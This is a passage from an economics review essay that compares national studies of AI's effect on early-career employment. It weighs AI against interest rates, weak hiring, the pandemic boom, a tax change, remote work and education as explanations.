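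The timing of the fall is less certain than it looks, because more of it comes after ChatGPT's release when the economists use the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The additional fall is also large in jobs that people can't do at home and absent from jobs that they can. That pattern is odd for a technology used on a screen, and it is another reason not to treat the postings as a measure of AI's effect.

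### Finland and Norway

Finland is the clearest exception. In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) repeated the main Stanford analyses with records covering the whole population. They found no systematic loss of young people's jobs linked to AI exposure, and no divergence in wages. Youth employment fell modestly, which they attribute to demographic change. If there are fewer people in their early twenties, fewer will have jobs even if the employment rate stays the same.

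The Swedish economists report that the Finnish result also holds when the comparison is made within employers, so a difference in method doesn't easily explain the contrast with Sweden. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that Finland's labor market structure and policies may have protected beginners. Timing may also explain the contrast, because Sweden's decline was so small at first that a study of Swedish data ending a year or so earlier would have found little too.

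According to NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Facius and Iacono found the same tendency in Norway as in Sweden and the United States, using data going back to 2015, but the effects were too small to be statistically significant. Iacono said it was too early to tell whether young people would find it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI.

### Britain

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. In an interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), he explained that he scores each firm by the average exposure of its employees' occupations to AI, then compares more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT's release. The two groups followed similar trends before the release and gradually diverged afterward.

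Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that employment at highly exposed firms fell by 4.5 percent on average and junior positions by 5.8 percent, and that these firms became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. In Klein Teeselink's design, the employment figures are declines relative to less exposed firms, though Vickers writes that the firms "reduced" employment by these amounts. Job postings fell most for technical roles such as software engineer and data analyst, while postings for sales representatives and other customer-facing roles rose slightly.

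Klein Teeselink found the divergence only in well-paid industries and occupations. This fits the explanation that AI is affecting professional office work, but it would also fit a slump in finance and technology. He told Singh that salaries fell as well, unlike in Denmark and Finland. He said the results could all reflect uncertainty, with firms holding back on hiring because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years, rather than because AI has already replaced anyone. Either cause would leave graduates with fewer jobs, but a hiring freeze caused by uncertainty could end if employers decide they need junior staff.

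Two studies associate AI with fewer job postings. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that British postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5 percent below the level expected from hiring patterns before ChatGPT. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of postings in 39 countries and found an average decline of 6.1 percent in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate. Both studies have the weaknesses of postings data, including the difficulty of separating the effects of AI from those of the 2022 interest rate rises.

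Klein Teeselink and Carey also argue that AI's effect on a job depends on which parts of it AI can do. If AI takes over the hard parts, more people can do the job and pay should fall. If it takes over the easy parts, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people qualify and pay should rise. They find early signs of this in salaries. Losing the easy tasks would be bad for beginners even if no job disappeared, because those are the tasks they can do on their first day.

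### Europe as a whole

National studies use different records and methods, so their numbers are hard to compare. *Across the Atlantic* (Piergiovanni Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to the European Union and the United States. It used Revelio's employment data for 2,150 large firms in the EU and 3,907 in the United States, and counted staff in Revelio's two lowest seniority levels as early-career. The table shows changes from October 2022 to October 2025. Its last two rows compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth in the same firms.

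| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level staff, all occupations | −8.1% | −8.6% |
| Junior staff, all occupations | −6.4% | −7.2% |
| Entry-level staff, most exposed relative to least | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior staff, most exposed relative to least | −4.0% | −5.3% |

Entry-level employment fell by about 8 percent overall, and only about 3 percent more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, so much of the decline must have a cause that affected beginners in all kinds of work. Some of the decline may reflect promotions rather than lost jobs. The number of staff one level higher grew by 17.2 percent in the EU and 10.3 percent in the United States, and some of them are presumably former juniors.

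The European and American figures are not fully independent either, because multinationals with enough staff in both places appear in both samples. A company that freezes graduate recruitment worldwide would contribute to the decline in both sets of figures.

The choice of exposure score is a more serious weakness. Piergiovanni Bagnoli and colleagues rank occupations by the tone of news coverage about AI and their tasks. They preferred this score partly because, in a trial on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, junior employment losses increased consistently with exposure. With the news-based score, junior employment in those companies fell by 1.9 percent in the least exposed fifth of occupations and 12.4 percent in the most exposed. With the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, the falls were 5.4 and 9.2 percent. Picking the score that gives the clearest pattern is likely to exaggerate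 the link with AI, at least in the American figures.

Research on European firms of all kinds has found no loss of jobs so far. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI raises workers' output in the short run and does not replace them. They used data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Because successful firms may both buy AI and hire more people, they assigned each European firm the adoption rate of comparable American firms instead of relying on its own decision to adopt. That rate should reflect how useful AI is in the firm's line of business, not how well the firm is doing. Using this method, they estimate that AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent.

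The method fails if something else, such as a worldwide software boom, affected the same kinds of firms on both continents. The finding also concerns total employment, which can hide a drop in graduate hiring. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no clear link between an industry's AI adoption and its total employment in Europe or the United States, which again can hide a drop in graduate hiring.

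### Australia and call centers

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI has a larger effect on beginners in Australia, where Altman was speaking, than in the United States. According to City AM's *Goldman*, 10 percent occupational exposure to AI is associated with annual entry-level employment growth that is more than 0.6 percentage points lower in Australia and more than 0.2 points lower in the United States. For workers of all levels, the difference is 0.1 points in the United States, France and Canada.

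If the relationship is linear, entry-level employment in an Australian occupation with 50 points more exposure than another would grow about 3 percentage points a year more slowly, leaving it roughly 9 percent behind after three years. The estimate is a correlation, so other causes of slower office hiring in Australia could have contributed. It is still a reason to doubt that Altman's optimism applied to Australian graduates.

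City AM also lists call centers, whose work Altman had expected AI to take over entirely, among the industries furthest below their historical employment trends. Offshoring and ordinary software, such as apps that let customers change their own bookings, could account for some of that gap. In information and communications services, which are also highly exposed to AI, employment growth has slowed in almost all major developed economies since 2022. Purely national causes are unlikely to explain such a widespread slowdown, but interest rates also rose in most of these economies.

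### Where the countries agree

The studies differ in age as well as method. The table gives the final month of each study's data, or its publication date if that month is unknown.

| Place | Study | Latest data | Result for young or junior workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Down in several exposed occupations, but no more where employers encourage chatbots |
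| Denmark | Bonin and colleagues | 2025 | Adopters' total employment 8% below trend, mainly through workers under 30 |
| Sweden | Lodefalk and colleagues | June 2025 | Down 5.5% in exposed jobs, relative to others |
| Finland | Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Published January 2026 | No systematic effect |
| Norway | Facius and Iacono | Published 2026 | Small decline, not significant |
| Britain | Klein Teeselink | 2025 | Junior positions down 5.8% at exposed firms, relative to others |
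| European Union | Piergiovanni Bagnoli and colleagues | October 2025 | Down 3 to 4% in exposed jobs, relative to others |

None of these studies finds mass job losses, which supports the broadest reading of Altman's statement. Most find that beginners in work exposed to AI have done somewhat worse than other beginners. Where researchers could tell how this happened, as in the British research and the Danish central bank's study, employers had reduced hiring.

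The relative declines in Sweden, Britain and the EU were roughly 3 to 6 percent. The Swedish and EU studies compare jobs within the same employers, so it is fairer to compare them with the Stanford study's within-firm estimates, roughly 5 to 12 percent, than with the 19 percent shortfall in the American payroll data. The American decline still appears larger, but the gap is smaller than in the headline figures.

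The evidence from different countries is much less consistent on whether AI is responsible. The best direct test, Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of Danish workplaces, provides evidence against this, but their data end 17 months before Altman's statement. In Sweden, the decline among young workers was still accelerating six months after the Danish data end. If AI began to replace beginners on a noticeable scale only in 2025, the Danish data ended too early to show it.

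## Explanations other than AI

The Danish workplace comparison suggests that something besides AI reduced early-career employment, but it doesn't show what. Economists have proposed higher interest rates, a weak job market, the end of the pandemic boom, remote work and changes in education. Any of these could make it harder for young people to find work. But to explain the data without AI, a cause must have affected young people in jobs exposed to AI more than their older colleagues and more than people their own age in other jobs. It must also have lasted until mid-2026, when the gap in the ADP payroll records was still widening.

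### Timing and interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that young people's employment in exposed jobs started to fall too soon after ChatGPT's release for AI to be the main cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer. The paper responds to the first version of the Stanford payroll study, from August 2025, in which almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023.

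If AI caused this, companies must have decided within about six months that a chatbot could replace junior staff, and then reorganized work around it. But ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that promised to keep companies' data private, didn't come out until August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10 percent of US firms with at least 250 employees planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. SIEPR also calls the timing somewhat surprising, because AI models could do so little in 2022.

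Iscenko and Curto Millet blame the Federal Reserve rather than AI. In 238 million US job postings, vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Fed started raising interest rates that March and had added more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). On this account, employers first stopped advertising jobs, and employment fell months later because they were no longer replacing people who left.

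A general hiring freeze can also look like a problem confined to young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or layoffs would shrink the 22-to-25 group by a quarter. Older groups would stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

A much milder slowdown in hiring could produce the decline in the ADP records. If everyone starts at 22 and stays in the occupation, about 90 percent of the 22-to-25 group in June 2026 had been hired since November 2022. Hiring 12 percent fewer people over that period would then have shrunk the group by 11 percent, the decline that the Stanford economists found in exposed jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite LinkedIn data showing that in July 2025 overall hiring was 18 percent below its pre-pandemic rate and entry-level hiring was 23 percent below.

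Workers turn 26 and leave the youngest age group in every occupation, so aging explains the gap between exposed and other jobs only if hiring slowed more in exposed ones. Interest rates are the proposed reason for such a difference. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed quintile work in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries among the most sensitive to borrowing costs. They cite a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner, which found that changes in monetary policy most affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate.

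In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from the same study to argue the opposite. They found that occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. When they later controlled for this sensitivity, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile had fallen 17.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 17.9 points without the control.

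The nearly unchanged number is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zens and colleagues measured the effects of interest rate changes before 2020, which came mostly through goods-producing industries, and did not separate workers by age. Their estimates may therefore miss a software company that stopped hiring graduates in 2022 because its investors could no longer borrow cheaply, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly acknowledge.

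Tucker tested interest rates another way, by estimating how employment and hiring in each industry respond in the quarters after an unexpected change in monetary policy. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive. Tucker also calculated that the unexpected changes up to 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by spring 2025. If that share applies to the 12 percent decline in the Census records, interest rates account for at most 3 percentage points of it. Interest rates do not explain the rapid drop in hiring. However, the estimate includes only unexpected changes, so it may understate the effect of expected rate rises.

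Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, give interest rates a much larger role. They measured unemployment risk, the number of people claiming unemployment insurance divided by the number employed, for each broad occupation in each state. This risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in AI-exposed occupations, but the gap shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters since 2023. The change closely follows the Fed's main interest rate. ChatGPT seems to have had a large effect if they leave that rate out of the analysis, but once they account for it, they find no significant extra effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release.

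This shows how easily a study can attribute to ChatGPT a change that began earlier. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were responsible. The rate rose in 2022 and stayed high for years, so anything else that changed in 2022 and lasted would also correlate closely with it.

Interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and then came down, but young workers in AI-exposed jobs kept falling further behind until mid-2026. This is a better reason to doubt that rates explain most of the decline.

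The Stanford economists largely accept the criticism about timing. In their February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the losses before 2024. The timing objection is less relevant to the decline from 2024 onward, which is not too early for AI to have caused. But that decline has become less certain since that note, because their within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile has shrunk considerably.

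Employers might also have cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve. Frank and colleagues cite a randomized experiment that makes this explanation less likely. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do in office jobs raised their estimates of how much it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

If AI was replacing beginners, postings for junior jobs should have fallen faster than those for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in occupations exposed to AI, the two fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior postings stabilized sooner. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reported a similar result, according to Frank and colleagues. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, however, found a considerably steeper fall in junior postings. Despite this disagreement, the studies agree that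 the weakness in postings began before ChatGPT was released.

### A job market with little hiring

Interest rates are one possible reason for a broader slowdown. In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which employers keep their staff but add few new people. US job openings have declined steadily since April 2023, while layoffs have stayed low. This affects people looking for their first job, who depend on new openings, much more than people who already have jobs. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate fell by 2.2 percentage points among 18- to 24-year-olds and rose slightly among those aged 25 to 64.

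In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens tried to measure how much each of five factors contributed. They related people's employment in the Current Population Survey to conditions in their state that month, including the number of job openings and demand for workers with AI skills. The table gives their results for recent college graduates, in percentage points.

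| | Employment rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | −2.64 | +2.20 |
| More AI-related openings | −0.79 | +1.68 |
| Contraction in manufacturing | +2.22 | −1.60 |
| Two other factors | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| All five factors | −1.06 | +2.18 |
| Actual change | −3.23 | +1.98 |

Rodgers and Kassens conclude that the business cycle caused most of the fall in graduates' employment and that AI added to it. The table supports this only weakly. The five factors together explain just a third of the fall. The estimates also imply that the loss of manufacturing jobs raised graduates' employment rate by more than 2 percentage points, which is hard to believe and suggests that the estimates reflect other differences between states.

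Rodgers and Kassens's AI measure also has little to do with replacing beginners. It counts postings that ask for skills such as machine learning, and they say it does not capture whether firms use AI to automate jobs. A fall in job openings is not clearly a separate explanation either, because AI could cause it. If a company decides that AI will do the work of two graduates and never advertises the posts, openings fall, and this method would attribute the loss to the business cycle.

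A weak job market explains why young people have done worse than older ones and why the decline came through hiring rather than layoffs, but it does not by itself explain why young accountants have done worse than young electricians. Hiring must also have slowed more in occupations more exposed to AI to produce that difference.

### The end of the pandemic boom

Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well during the pandemic, partly because people could do the work from home, so some of their later decline could be a return to normal. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations reached a low in early 2022, then rose, and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. It has stayed close to its pre-pandemic level.

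New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) ÷ share of all jobs

The gap compares a graduating class's share of the jobs started in a month in occupations highly exposed to AI with its share of all jobs started that month. If the class of 2022 took 8 percent of the jobs in exposed occupations and 10 percent of all jobs, its gap would be −20 percent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse on this measure than the classes of 2013 to 2020 did at the same stage. Their shortfall began before ChatGPT was released and hardly changed when it came out. Recent classes were also underrepresented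 in well-paid jobs, so the problem was not specific to work exposed to AI.

This is good evidence that something was already wrong in early 2022. It is less informative about what happened later, because the LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024, and much of the decline in the ADP records came in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, helped fund the research.

The Stanford economists find the same pandemic boom in the ADP records of firms they can track back to 2018. The table shows young people's employment in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, in percentage points.

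| Period | Difference from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | about +13 |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| Mid-2026 | about −17 |

Since their peak in mid-2020, jobs exposed to AI have lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have ended in late 2022, when the gain had disappeared, but the decline continued for more than three years after that.

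That makes it unlikely that the end of the boom explains everything, but the calculation is a poor test of whether companies hired too many office workers. The peak came in mid-2020, when lockdowns had closed restaurants and other workplaces where few jobs are exposed to AI. Much of the 13-point gain therefore probably came from a collapse in employment in the comparison group. The hiring boom in technology came later, when employment in exposed jobs was already falling relative to other jobs. Companies that hired too many graduates in 2021 might also have hired unusually few for several years afterward, which would push employment below its old level even if AI had no effect.

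### Technology firms and a tax change

Postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then dropped sharply. Frank and colleagues consider this consistent with technology companies correcting for overhiring. They also mention a change to Section 174 of the US tax code. From the 2022 tax year, companies had to deduct domestic research spending, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once.

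Before the tax change, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no taxable profit. If it could then deduct at most a fifth of those salaries in the first year, it would owe tax on at least $800,000 that it had already spent. This would have made developers more expensive to employ just as job postings for them began to fall. Frank and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the tax change's effect on employment.

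Both explanations are plausible for young programmers, but neither accounts for the wider pattern. In the ADP records, the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, and shrinks only slightly when technology firms are excluded. Pay for receptionists and bookkeepers also doesn't usually count as research spending.

### Remote work

Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation because it affected many of the same occupations as AI and there is good reason to think it hurts beginners in particular. A new analyst needs someone to check the work and explain mistakes, which is harder at a distance. Researchers who studied software engineers at a large company found that sitting near coworkers increased the feedback they received by 18 percent. If juniors learn more slowly and take more of their managers' time, employers have less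 reason to hire them.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, compared the two explanations using 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They ranked occupations in two ways, first by AI exposure, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and then by the share of 2021–22 postings that offered remote or hybrid work. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they are identical.

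Such a close match can lead researchers to identify the wrong cause. Suppose remote work reduces junior hiring by 10 percent wherever employers adopt it, and AI has no effect. If 80 percent of AI-exposed occupations and 20 percent of others adopt remote work, junior hiring falls by an average of 8 percent in exposed occupations and 2 percent elsewhere. A researcher who looks only at AI exposure would attribute the 6-point difference to AI. Comparing occupations with the same amount of remote work would show that AI had no effect.

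Lambert and Schindler made that kind of comparison by estimating both effects together. The table shows how much the junior share of new hires changed in 2023–2025, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

| | AI exposure | Remote-work exposure |
|---|---|---|
| By state and occupation, estimated separately | −1.34 | −1.69 |
| By state and occupation, estimated together | −0.41 | −1.42 |
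| By firm and occupation, estimated separately | −1.59 | −1.88 |
| By firm and occupation, estimated together | −0.45 | −1.57 |

Most of remote work's apparent effect remains, while AI's shrinks by more than two-thirds. The estimates suggest that by 2025, roughly one in 20 new hires for financial analyst jobs had shifted from a junior to a senior worker, relative to carpentry.

Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had similar exposure to both AI and remote work but differed in whether they advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22. The junior share of hires and the share of postings open to people with little experience later fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that advertised such jobs. The researchers had no equivalent data on which firms adopted AI, and they do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market.

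When the Stanford economists added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work data to their own analysis, the 17.9-point gap for young workers shrank only to 15.2 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

The studies may conflict because they define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's seniority levels, while the Stanford team used age. Lambert and Schindler also relied on online profiles, and the Stanford team on payroll records. Payroll records are more reliable about who has a job, but Lambert and Schindler cover four countries. Nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflict.

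Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, even among jobs people can't do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, which is harder to attribute to remote work. Their examples of exposed jobs in this group include bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists.

The timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation. The largest shift to working from home came in 2020, but companies still hired many graduates in 2021. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers changed their hiring only when emergency arrangements became permanent. That is reasonable for 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't obviously explain why the ADP gap kept widening until 2026.

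Remote work may have contributed to the rise in unemployment among young college graduates since 2019. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais that it accounts for 64 percent of that rise. If the estimate refers to the rise from 3.1 to 3.7 percent found by New York Fed economists, remote work added about 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

### Education

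Controlling for education weakens the Stanford result more than controlling for any other factor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had a college degree in 2017, so they compared jobs with similar proportions of graduates. The table shows how many percentage points young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell relative to the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026.

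| Control | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

With the education control, the estimate for firms tracked since 2018 is significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and the estimate for firms tracked since 2021 is not significant even at that level. The estimates with all three controls are not significant either.

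An occupation's share of graduates could reflect a cause other than AI. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may have arrived less prepared. The Cleveland Fed economists also found that, for two decades, young graduates had been taking longer to find jobs. If employers have become less interested in new graduates for reasons like these, occupations that employ many of them will decline whether or not AI can do the work.

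If AI mainly replaces textbook knowledge, as the Stanford economists suggest, it may affect jobs that require a degree more than others, and controlling for education would then remove some of AI's own effect. Suppose AI eliminates one in ten junior jobs in every occupation that requires a degree and none elsewhere. Comparing only occupations with the same share of graduates would show no effect of AI, even though AI caused every loss. The comparison would give the same result if poor schooling had caused the losses, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

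For this reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education control as the ends of a range, about 9 to 18 points in one sample and 6 to 19 in the other. The higher figures are more accurate if the graduate share mostly reflects work that AI can do, and the lower ones if it reflects separate problems in the graduate job market. The range describes how strongly exposure is associated with job losses. Even the lower figures aren't a minimum for AI's effect, because other causes could explain them too.

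The education control also has a practical problem, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has a graduate share above 35 percent. The comparison group therefore has no graduate-heavy job such as accounting. The middle quintile includes more graduate jobs. Subtracting the study's published estimates for the middle quintile from those for the most exposed gives a gap of 16.6 points without controls and 14.0 with the education control in firms tracked since 2018. In firms tracked since 2021, the gap goes from 19.3 to 15.5 points. The published tables don't give the uncertainty of these differences, but they suggest that much of the sharp weakening under the education control comes from using the least exposed jobs as the benchmark.

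In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has declined overall, and AI exposure makes less difference than in non-graduate occupations, which fits a general problem with graduate jobs. Where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment of workers up to age 30 has grown in the least exposed occupations and fallen in the most exposed. Worse schooling among graduates can't easily explain that pattern.

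Frank and colleagues offer some evidence on whether AI has made graduates' knowledge less valuable. They used course syllabi to estimate how much of each student's education covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster, the opposite of what we would expect if AI had made their skills redundant. But the extra pay associated with working in an occupation more exposed to AI shrank by about 70 percent. Neither result is strong, because the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier and the salaries are Revelio's estimates.

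### Causes that work together

More than one of these explanations can be true. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that first remote work and then AI harmed entry-level jobs. When staff began working from home in 2020, companies moved conversations and routines into shared documents, message threads and customer service tickets. Deming compares this to shipping containers, which made cargo easier for machines to handle. A junior employee's task is easier to hand to AI once it exists as a written request with a digital result.

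Deming cites Gregor Schubert's finding that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI later. If so, some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work may have come through AI, and controlling for remote work would hide that part of AI's effect. The shares that different economists assign to interest rates, remote work and job openings can't be added together, because they refer to different outcomes and the causes overlap.

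Most of these explanations don't easily account for some of the evidence that AI reduced entry-level employment. Among GitHub's customers, junior hiring fell more at firms that bought Copilot because their contracts came up for review earlier. Higher interest rates, weak demand and remote work affected customers with early and late reviews alike, so they can't easily explain the difference. Interest rates, remote work and education also don't obviously explain why the losses in the ADP records are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, though a slump in routine office work might.
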